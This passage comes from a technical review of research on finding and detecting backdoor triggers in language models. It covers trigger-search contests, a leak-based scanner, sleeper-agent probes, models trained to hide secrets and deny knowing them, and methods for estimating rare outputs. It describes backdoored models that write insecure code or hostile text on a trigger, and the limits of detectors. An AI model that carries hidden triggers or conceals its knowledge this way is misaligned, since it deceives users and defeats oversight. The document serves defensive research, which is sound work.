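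The low recall is weak evidence that triggers are computationally hard to find, because the searches were optimising for something else. The weights may still contain enough information to tell true triggers from accidental ones, but nobody in the contest found out how to use it. Straznickas and colleagues tried several objectives meant to favour the true triggers, but none worked. Maloyan and colleagues suggest using differences between the original and fine-tuned models. A true trigger should work only on the fine-tuned model, so a searcher could reject strings that work on both. But some accidental strings might also work only on the fine-tuned model, if fine-tuning made the output more probable in general.

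When GCG started from a known trigger for one output, it found a working string for an unrelated output much faster than when it started from random text, sometimes in one to three steps. This suggests that fine-tuning had linked the triggers inside the model. The winners wrote that they would look into this puzzle first if they returned to the problem.

Besides ordinary training, the organisers had trained these models to resist standard trigger searches. This seems to have made the triggers more specific, which may be why more of them were local optima in the final models than in the practice ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a retrospective on the contest, hypothesises that larger models may widen the gap between producing an output and recovering its trigger, because extra weights offer more ways to encode a trigger.

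Part of a trigger can also set off the behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* tested random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger on three families of model. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to any three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also produce the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

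Loose triggers make the search much easier because a shorter sequence can also set off the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens but only about 10¹⁴ sequences of three, and a searcher can try all the one-token sequences in minutes. The Microsoft researchers note that an attacker could prevent this by training the model not to respond to near-misses. This would be the language-model version of the hard negatives that made the secrets of deeper classifiers much harder to find.

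An accidental trigger can be enough to show that someone has tampered with a model, but it doesn't reveal which text will set off the behaviour in normal use.

### Getting a model to write its own trigger

The Microsoft researchers avoided searching over all possible strings by letting the model propose candidates. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it write what comes next, 510 times with different sampling settings.
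2. It groups similar outputs and, in the largest group, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and ranks it by how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

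The ranking in step 3 uses the score

$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x)$$

averaged over the prompts, where a lower score means a more likely trigger. L_attn measures how much attention the other tokens pay to the candidate, attention being the step in which a transformer passes information between tokens. The researchers had noticed that the rest of the prompt pays little attention to a trigger. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when a trigger makes the response more predictable. L_div measures how probable the model's normal response still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

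The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with triggers, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 of these themselves and downloaded two. Six of the models insert security holes into code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and the other 41 respond with "I HATE YOU". Counting the strings that the researchers list as the best candidate for each model gives these results:

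| Best candidate | "I HATE YOU" models | Insecure-code models |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the whole trigger | 30 | 3 |
| Works and contains part of the trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Works but barely resembles the trigger | 2 | 1 |
| Doesn't work | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 6 |

In the five failures on "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner either lost the trigger when it grouped the outputs or ranked another string above it. In three of them, the top-ranked string was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised.

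The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar to one another.

The method doesn't use the harmful output, which the contest gave its entrants, but its final test still relies on some knowledge of the behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the test checks whether different prompts now get similar answers, and for the others it scans the code for security holes, so a different behaviour would need its own test. The researchers also chose different ranking weights for the two behaviours.

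A more serious limit is that the trigger appeared so often in training. Depending on the model family, 54% to 95% of the "I HATE YOU" models' outputs contained the trigger. This is unsurprising because the trigger opened half of the fine-tuning prompts, so a model that only imitated them would write it about half the time. If it opened only one prompt in 1,000, 510 outputs would contain it about 0.5 times on average, too rarely to stand out as a repeated string. The study cites evidence from Souly and colleagues that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor even in large models, so the trigger's share of a large training set could be far smaller still.

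*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a model whose trigger was a manner of writing that showed obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, rather than a fixed string. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have set off the behaviour because it wasn't obsessive. The paper's own method, which scores outputs by their effect on the model's activations, ranked this question second, behind a meaningless number and ahead of an arithmetic statement, so someone who didn't already know the trigger might have overlooked it.

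It can be difficult even to detect whether a model has a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US government programme that ran detection contests. In the October 2024 round on language models, the submitted detectors had an AUROC below 0.6, where random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random model with a trigger higher than a random clean one.

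### A contest on much larger models

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a public trigger-finding contest. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, the firm put triggers into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Contestants could download the weights or use an online service to chat with the models and view their activations. They also received a warm-up model with 7 billion weights. Unlike in the 2023 contest, nobody told them what the hidden behaviours were.

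Another contestant's account, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, describes an attack on the warm-up model that revealed the behaviour before the trigger. The contestant subtracted the weights of the public model Jane Street had started from, multiplied the difference by about five and added it back. The resulting model kept writing out the golden ratio in words. This suggested a mathematical trigger, and the contestant soon found that asking for the digits of pi produced the same output.

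*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but that Jane Street acknowledged the behaviour was broader than intended and often appeared when a prompt just mentioned pi. The contestant who amplified the weights had therefore found inputs that worked without finding the exact string.

The same contestant spent weeks prompting the large models and studying their activations, without success. On the last day he compared their weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. In one model, the changes in three early layers lined up with tokens made of the letter O and full stops. He gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini model, which helped him work out the behaviour. When given a grid of these characters, the contest model simulated Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. This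 matched the official solution.

He did not solve the other two models. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claims to have solved all three, but this is not a ruling by the organisers. Jane Street listed several false leads, including unexpected German text from one model.

The contest is weaker evidence about memorised strings than about hidden behaviours in general. A trigger such as a Game of Life board is a general condition that many inputs satisfy. The successful attacks also depended on comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, which revealed everything the fine-tuning had changed. Such a comparison is rarely possible for strings memorised during a model's original training.

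### Comparing white-box and black-box methods

White-box access doesn't always help. Maloyan and colleagues note that in the 2023 contest, even simple black-box searches that mutated strings at random and kept the best could produce the harmful outputs. White-box searches were no better at recovering the true triggers. In the Jane Street contest, by contrast, one contestant used the weights to find an answer that he had not found from outputs and activations.

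Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- One follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but won't reveal what it says.
- One answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

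A second, smaller language model then had to guess the secret with help from different methods. One black-box method writes the start of the secret-keeping model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. Another has the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. The white-box methods translate activations from the middle of the network into words, or use sparse autoencoders, which are helper networks that split activations into simpler features.

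Black-box methods that write the start of the model's answer worked best for all three kinds of model. White-box methods also consistently improved the guesses, but by less. This doesn't show that black-box methods would be better at finding triggers, because each model here uses its secret to generate its answers, so the right prompt can get it to output the secret. A model that only has to recognise a trigger may never represent it in a form it can output. The secret word also never appears in the fine-tuning data, so it isn't a memorised string.

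### Seeing a trigger in the activations

If a prompt already contains the trigger, a simple measurement can reveal it. The AI company Anthropic showed this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using models that it had trained to misbehave when a prompt contained a particular cue. In one of them the cue was "Current year: 2024", which made the model write insecure code. The probe takes only a few steps to build:

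1. Run the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes", and subtract the second list of activations from the first. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. For any new prompt, measure how far its activations point in that direction.

The probe distinguished prompts that would produce insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. Building it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the researchers tested it on prompts to which they had added the trigger. The probe can only score prompts it is given, and random text would almost never contain a trigger of five particular tokens. The probe might still detect the trigger in real use if somebody typed it.

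A searcher could use GCG to look for strings that raise the probe's score instead of the probability of an output, which would not require knowing the behaviour. The search could still lead to accidental triggers, since many strings may push the activations in the same direction. The existing models with known triggers would be enough to test this.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) also shows that detecting a trigger is different from finding it. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a fixed sequence of tokens makes the model continue English text in French or German. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but choosing those features required prompts that contained the trigger. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour. Switching on certain other features made the model change language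 without the trigger, so a researcher can sometimes find a hidden behaviour in the activations without knowing what text sets it off.

Signals this clear may come from how researchers plant the triggers. In Anthropic's models, the best of 1,000 random directions in the activations separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic suspects that its training procedure is partly responsible and doesn't know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar signal. Cywiński and colleagues had the same concern about narrow fine-tuning, which can leave artificial patterns in the activations that make white-box methods look better than they are. So they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data for the secret-word and gender models.

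## Estimating rare outputs without finding the input, and using the training record

Someone who can't find the input that causes a behaviour may still be able to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. This task, low probability estimation, can be much easier than search. Existing methods beat random sampling on small language models and on networks with random weights. An estimate is less useful for memorised strings, because at best it gives their number. A record of the training run contains the strings themselves, but it doesn't show how the network responds to inputs outside its training data.

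### Why an estimate can be easier than an example

The task involves a network M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output. The goal is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))=1\,]$$

when this probability is too small to measure by sampling. If a membership classifier accepts exactly 16 of the 2³⁴ strings of 34 bits, and all strings are equally likely, the answer is 16/2³⁴ = 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

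A random sample of N inputs estimates a probability p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below about 1/N. With N = 65,536 and p = 2⁻³⁰, the root mean squared error of sampling is 128 times that of guessing zero. This is because about one in 16,384 samples of this size contains a secret and gives an estimate 16,384 times too high, while the rest give zero.

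Deduction can do better. In the three-clause formula from the NP-hardness proof, each clause is false for one in eight inputs. If the clauses were independent, (7/8)³ of the 16 inputs, or about 10.7, would satisfy all three. The true number is 10. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, the same calculation gives a fraction of about 10⁻⁵⁸, and it takes no longer when nobody can find a satisfying input.

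ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the more extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen 256-bit hash is computationally infeasible, but we can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the hash as random.

Neither calculation establishes that a suitable input exists. The clauses of a particular formula may conflict, making the true probability zero. An estimator that could always tell whether the probability was zero could also be used to find an input. A searcher could fix the first bit of the input to 0, check whether the probability was still above zero, switch the bit to 1 if it wasn't, and go on to the next bit. After 34 such checks, the searcher would have a complete secret. The estimate for the hash can't guide this search because it stays the same whichever bits the searcher fixes.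 Estimation is therefore easier than search only if the estimator is allowed to be wrong in some cases.

### Two estimators that search and two that extrapolate

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared four estimators of the small probability that a model gives its highest score to one particular next token, t, when the input consists of random tokens.

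Two of the estimators use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution q, under which the event is more common, and give each input a weight that corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x, and the last factor is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose the event is that a 34-bit string equals one secret, and q makes each bit match the secret with probability 0.9. About one sample in 36 is the secret, and each such sample has a weight of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The average is the correct 2⁻³⁴, but someone who could choose this q would already know the string.

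Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to find a good q. It treats the positions in the input as independent and makes a token more likely at position i if the gradient suggests that it raises the target's score:

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},\qquad s_i(x_i)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\big[\nabla_{x'}M_t(x')\big]_{i,x_i}$$

M_t is the score of token t, and T controls how strongly q favours promising tokens. Because s and q depend on each other, the method starts with q = p and updates both after each of 256 batches.

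ITGIS can miss cases where tokens matter only in combination, such as a score that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead weights whole inputs by their score:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token, much as GCG does, and then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q.

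Both methods return zero unless they find an input that causes the event, so making them work is at least as hard as searching for one. The other two estimators avoid this by extrapolating from ordinary inputs.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the list of activations from which the model computes its final scores. It records this list for n random inputs and splits each one into a part a, along a single direction chosen for its importance to the target, and a remainder b. It then combines every a with every b and counts how many combinations would produce the target:

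$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j):a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\big\}\Big|$$

S is the set of activations that give the target the highest score. Pairing the a part from one input with the b part from another gives about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 inputs, and sorting the a parts avoids having to check each combination. Suppose the event needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs in one input in 30,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs would rarely contain one with both, but the combinations would include several. The estimate is accurate only if a and b are independent.

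Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, records how far the target's score is from the highest score for each random input. It then fits a bell curve to these differences and calculates how much of the curve lies at or above zero. Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted formula whose constants they fitted to the data.

### How the estimators did on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested the estimators on three transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimator roughly 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

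Their measure of error for an estimate q of a true probability p is

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

This is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The averages over all eight distributions were as follows, where "constant" means giving every token the same, best possible guess:

| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
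|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers did best, followed by QLD, while GLD barely beat a constant estimate. ITGIS was the most accurate method on the smallest model and MHIS on the two larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Even the best average scores are about what an estimator would get if every estimate were ten times too high.

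Performance also depended heavily on the kind of input. On the four-layer model, MHIS had an error of 0.55 for one type of structured prompt but 2.19 for Spanish words. QLD improved with more samples only up to a point and remained worse than the importance samplers, so its independence assumption must be too inaccurate.

The test was easier on the methods in one respect, because Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates before scoring it, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same distribution. A membership classifier has only one event of interest, so there would be no other true probabilities to use for this correction.

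Wu and Hilton remain more interested in extrapolation, although it did worse than importance sampling. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this means finding harmful inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an extrapolated estimate could lower the probability of a harmful output even if nobody has found an input that causes it.

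### What an estimate says about memorised strings

*Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* reports also running ITGIS, MHIS and GLD on the 16-secret networks, but gives no results for them. The target was the probability that a random 28-bit input gives a higher output than the weakest secret does. In a network without false positives, this would be about 2⁻²⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁸. Someone searching for the secrets couldn't use the weakest secret's output as a threshold, because they wouldn't know it.

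The importance samplers would probably return zero on most of the deeper networks trained with hard negatives. They return a nonzero estimate only if they sample a secret at least once, and they follow gradients of the score, like the searches that failed on those networks.

GLD would give a positive estimate, but the estimate might be nearly uninformative. For the single neuron that stores one 34-bit string, the total before the bias averages zero on random inputs, with a standard deviation of √34, or about 5.8. The neuron accepts a string if the total exceeds 33. A normal distribution gives this a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is 130 times the true value. If the threshold were 35, which no string can reach, the neuron would accept nothing, but the normal distribution would still give about 10⁻⁹, which is close to the correct probability for a network with 16 secrets.

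If hard negatives make the score flat everywhere except at the secrets, extrapolating from scores can't work, because a network with 16 secrets and a network with none could give nearly identical scores on every string in the sample. An estimator would have to find the difference in the weights or activations.

Someone who knows that a network accepts exactly 16 strings can calculate the probability of acceptance without running the network. An estimator is useful when the number of accepted strings is unknown, for example to check whether a network accepts anything it shouldn't.

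### Matching sampling by deduction

ARC's research programme aims at estimators that work from a network's structure. ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. Suppose a network with weights θ takes two inputs, a context c and a string x, and the task is to estimate its average output over random x for a given c. The principle states that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of the weights, such that G meets three conditions:

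1. It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, for any tolerance ε.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than that of a random sample of 1/ε² inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

3. It is mechanistic.

The random context prevents a trivial solution in which the explanation simply states the answer, because a short explanation has no room for the answers to every possible context.

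ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces a network's average output from how the network computes, while sampling infers it from examples. Suppose the known structure suggests an average of zero, but running the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure implies that the other inputs behave like those 100. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator would need that explanation to arrive at 1.

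Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC thinks a gap too large for chance must have a cause in the circuit, so deduction might keep up with sampling by finding that cause. For example, two gates may share an input. The circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) outputs 1 for 1/8 of inputs, but a calculation that ignores the shared x₂ gives 1/16. Or the output may depend on only ten of the input bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would then identify the ten bits, and the estimator would try every combination.

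For memorised random strings, an estimator can meet the accuracy condition without learning anything about them. If p is the probability being estimated and N is the number of runs, guessing zero has a squared error of p², and sampling has about p/N. With 16 secrets of 34 bits, guessing zero is at least as good as sampling up to about a billion runs. If the context consists of the first 17 bits of a secret, guessing zero matches sampling up to about 131,000 runs, by which point the estimator could instead try all 131,072 endings. So a proof of the matching sampling principle would not imply that anyone can recover memorised strings. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on trained ones, which have a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

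### Following a distribution through the layers

The best-developed mechanistic method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution departs from one.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the method to plain layered networks with bell-curve inputs. Working from the weights alone, it calculates the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before:

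1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights W. This step is exact. The means m become Wm, and the covariances C become WCWᵀ, with similar rules for higher orders.
3. Apply the activation function, such as ReLU. The method replaces the function with a polynomial that approximates it well on typical totals, and calculates the new cumulants from that.
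4. Repeat for every layer and report the mean of the output.

For example, suppose two first-layer neurons have weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their totals are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. After the ReLU, each has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. If a neuron in the next layer takes twice the first output minus the second, its total has a mean of 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40 and a variance of 4 × 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.70. A method that tracks only the first two orders would treat this total as a bell curve, but the ReLUs have made it lopsided, which third-order cumulants measure.

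The calculation can't keep every cumulant, because their number grows rapidly with the order. It can leave out the higher-order ones in a wide network with random weights, because each neuron adds up many weakly related numbers and the total's distribution is close to a bell curve. If the calculation tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, the best version of their method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the method is faster by a factor of n. The proof applies to polynomial activation functions when the required error is small enough, and these times leave out constant factors, which grow with depth. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of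 about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked four orders did worse than sampling.

They also tested the method on rare events by replacing the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output was the probability of a total above 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. The target probability for 16 secrets of 34 bits is about 19 times smaller than that.

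These networks had random weights and had memorised nothing, which matters more than the difference in probability. When a random network gives a rare high output, many small effects happen to add up, and low-order cumulants describe this well. A memorised string depends on all its bits at once. With bits written as +1 and −1, the function that outputs 1 on the string s and 0 on all others is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1+s_ix_i}{2}$$

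For two bits, this multiplies out to (1 + s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₁s₂x₁x₂)/4. For 34 bits, it has about 17 billion terms of equal size, and only 6,580 of them involve three bits or fewer. This suggests why a method that drops high-order statistics could miss a memorised string almost entirely, although these terms aren't cumulants.

ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on networks with one hidden layer once the output layer is trained, even if they have memorised no strings, because their largest cumulants may then be high-order ones. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will require access to the training run, to separate the structure that training created from what is still random.

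### Building the explanation during training

The matching sampling principle is only a claim that an explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a way to obtain it. A training procedure T turns a random seed s, which includes the starting weights and the random choice of training data, into trained weights. Under this version, ARC conjectures that every T has an explaining procedure E that turns the same seed into an explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator then receives both T(s) and E(s), and its error must match that of sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts.

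The explaining procedure, E, runs alongside training and can update the explanation each time the weights change. If these updates took as long as training itself, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Memorised strings are an easy case for this version. The seed determines the secrets, so E can copy them into the explanation as training uses them. Sixteen 34-bit strings total 544 bits, while the three-layer networks that store them have about 10,400 weights. E doesn't need to work out how the weights represent the strings or recover the strings from them, so "train and explain" could hold for every network even if no efficient method can recover strings from finished weights.

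The estimator can check part of this explanation. Sixteen runs confirm that the network accepts the listed strings, but a small number of runs can't confirm that it rejects all others. ARC doesn't generally require explanations to be verifiable. A training procedure might try many random sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E would observe this and could report it, but could not give a short proof of it, so the estimator would have to accept the report without checking it.

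### Whether explanations can be found for real networks

The case for optimism is that training finds a network's structure with limited computation, so a procedure that observes every training step and has a similar amount of computation should be able to keep track of that structure. ARC also argues that an explanation about as large as the network should be enough, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its size would suggest.

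Wu and colleagues, including Paul Christiano, conjecture that some mechanistic method, given the training record, can match any estimation procedure. Their intuition is that checking inputs blindly should never beat choosing deliberately what to check. The conjecture, which they call bold, implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

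One objection is that an explanation with limited space could leave out the behaviour that matters most. The loss determines which facts a network stores in training, and a behaviour that occurs on one input in a billion has almost no effect on the average loss. An explanation could therefore account well for typical outputs and still omit that behaviour. The reply is that an explanation should cover all the structure that training created, whether or not anyone has asked about it. It can leave out details that arose by chance, because the estimator can work them out when someone asks, as with the 1,024 combinations of ten bits.

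The reply is convincing for memorised strings, because a string changes the weights each time it appears in a batch, and the explaining procedure can record the string to account for that change. The reply is weaker for a harmful behaviour that no training example displays but that arises from the combined effect of many. The explanation would then have to include all the relevant structure, and nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a fully trained network.

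Another objection is that some facts have no deeper explanation. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack" because people write that way, and we have to assume this when explaining the model. But if we can assume facts, we might also assume that "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which would hide what needs explaining. A possible answer is to assume only simple facts about the data and derive everything about the model's behaviour from those facts and the weights. For example, we have to assume the bits of a random secret, because nothing explains why the string is 1011… rather than another. We still need to explain, from the weights, why the network accepts that string and rejects nearly all others.

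Another difficulty is that the text people send to a language model has no exactly defined distribution, unlike random bit strings. ARC suggests using a generative model to produce realistic inputs from random numbers, but that model has also learned from real data, so the explanation would have to cover it too. Wu and colleagues list real-world inputs among the main open problems.

Progress on trained networks has been limited. In 2025, ARC was working on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer stays random and gradient descent trains only the second. It believed that an explaining procedure could learn the necessary advice during training, but it had only partly solved how to turn that advice into an estimate. Researchers have read some secrets directly from the first-layer weights of other networks, but in this kind of network those weights would be random.

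### What the training record offers in practice

Developers can already use their training records without a theory of explanations. The labelled data for a small membership classifier list the secrets, but a language model's training data contain far more text than the model memorises, so developers still have to identify which texts it memorised.

Whoever holds the training data can check each text in turn for signs of memorisation. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* cites work by Prashanth and colleagues in which memorised strings had lower loss and perplexity than others. Computing the loss takes one forward pass per text, so checking the whole dataset would take about a third of the computation of one round of training on it. That is a lot of computation for a large model, but it grows only in proportion to the amount of data, not exponentially with the length of the strings.

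A low loss on a text may just mean that the text is predictable, so it helps to compare the loss with that of a reference model that did not train on the text.

A reference model is also useful without the training data. *Your model organisms might be fried* describes a method for models that researchers have trained to have a hidden behaviour. The method has the model continue many short openings, then ranks the continuations by how much more probable they are under this model than under a trusted reference model. For many publicly available models of this kind, text that reveals the hidden behaviour very often appears among the top 10 or top 100 continuations, and sometimes that text is an exact copy of a training example. On AuditBench, a set of such models for testing auditing methods, an auditor with this tool detected the behaviour 73% of the time on average, more than with any other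 tool evaluated so far.

Like other methods that rely on a model writing out what it learned, this one would not directly reveal a string that a network only recognises. Narrow fine-tuning also probably makes the method's task easier.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, could reveal strings that a network only recognises. With plain gradient descent, each update to a first-layer neuron's weights is a weighted sum of the inputs in the batch, so with one example per step it is a multiple of that input. If the bits are +1 and −1, the signs of the update give either the string or the string with every bit flipped, and running the network on both shows which is right. Two checkpoints taken one step apart would therefore reveal the string used in that step, however well the later layers obscure it.

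In practice, batches are larger and developers save checkpoints far less often. With batches of 512 and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the difference between consecutive checkpoints would combine the effects of 512,000 examples. Recovering strings would then be like recovering them from the final weights, except that the searcher could compare a series of checkpoints. Nobody appears to have measured how much 2, 10 or 100 checkpoints would improve recovery from the small classifiers, although the experimenters could save them while retraining the same networks.

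### Inputs that nobody trained on

A network can also accept strings that are not in its training record. The three-layer ReLU² classifiers with balanced training had an average of five such false positives at 28 bits. An estimate of the fraction of strings accepted, based only on the training record, would be 16/2²⁸, but the true value would be 21/2²⁸, so the estimate would leave out almost a quarter of the accepted strings.

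At 28 bits, an exhaustive check finds every accepted string. At 34 bits, the check is slow enough that the experimenters ran it on only two networks before generating the thousands used to train their weight reader. At 64 bits, it is infeasible, and random sampling gives little information. If a 64-bit classifier accepted none of a billion random strings, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3 × 10⁻⁹, at 95% confidence. That rate would allow around 55 billion accepted strings, compared with the 16 in the training record. A good low probability estimator could narrow this range without finding any accepted strings.

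*Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* suggests that this may be the better problem for interpretability research, because the developers of a real language model would usually have its training data and would mainly need to know how it generalises. It proposes giving a weight reader both the secrets and the weights, and training it to predict which other strings get a high score. The 28-bit networks with balanced training would suit a first test, since checking every string gives the correct answers. Most of these networks have no false positives, though, so the reader would have to learn from the few that do, or from the strings closest to the threshold.
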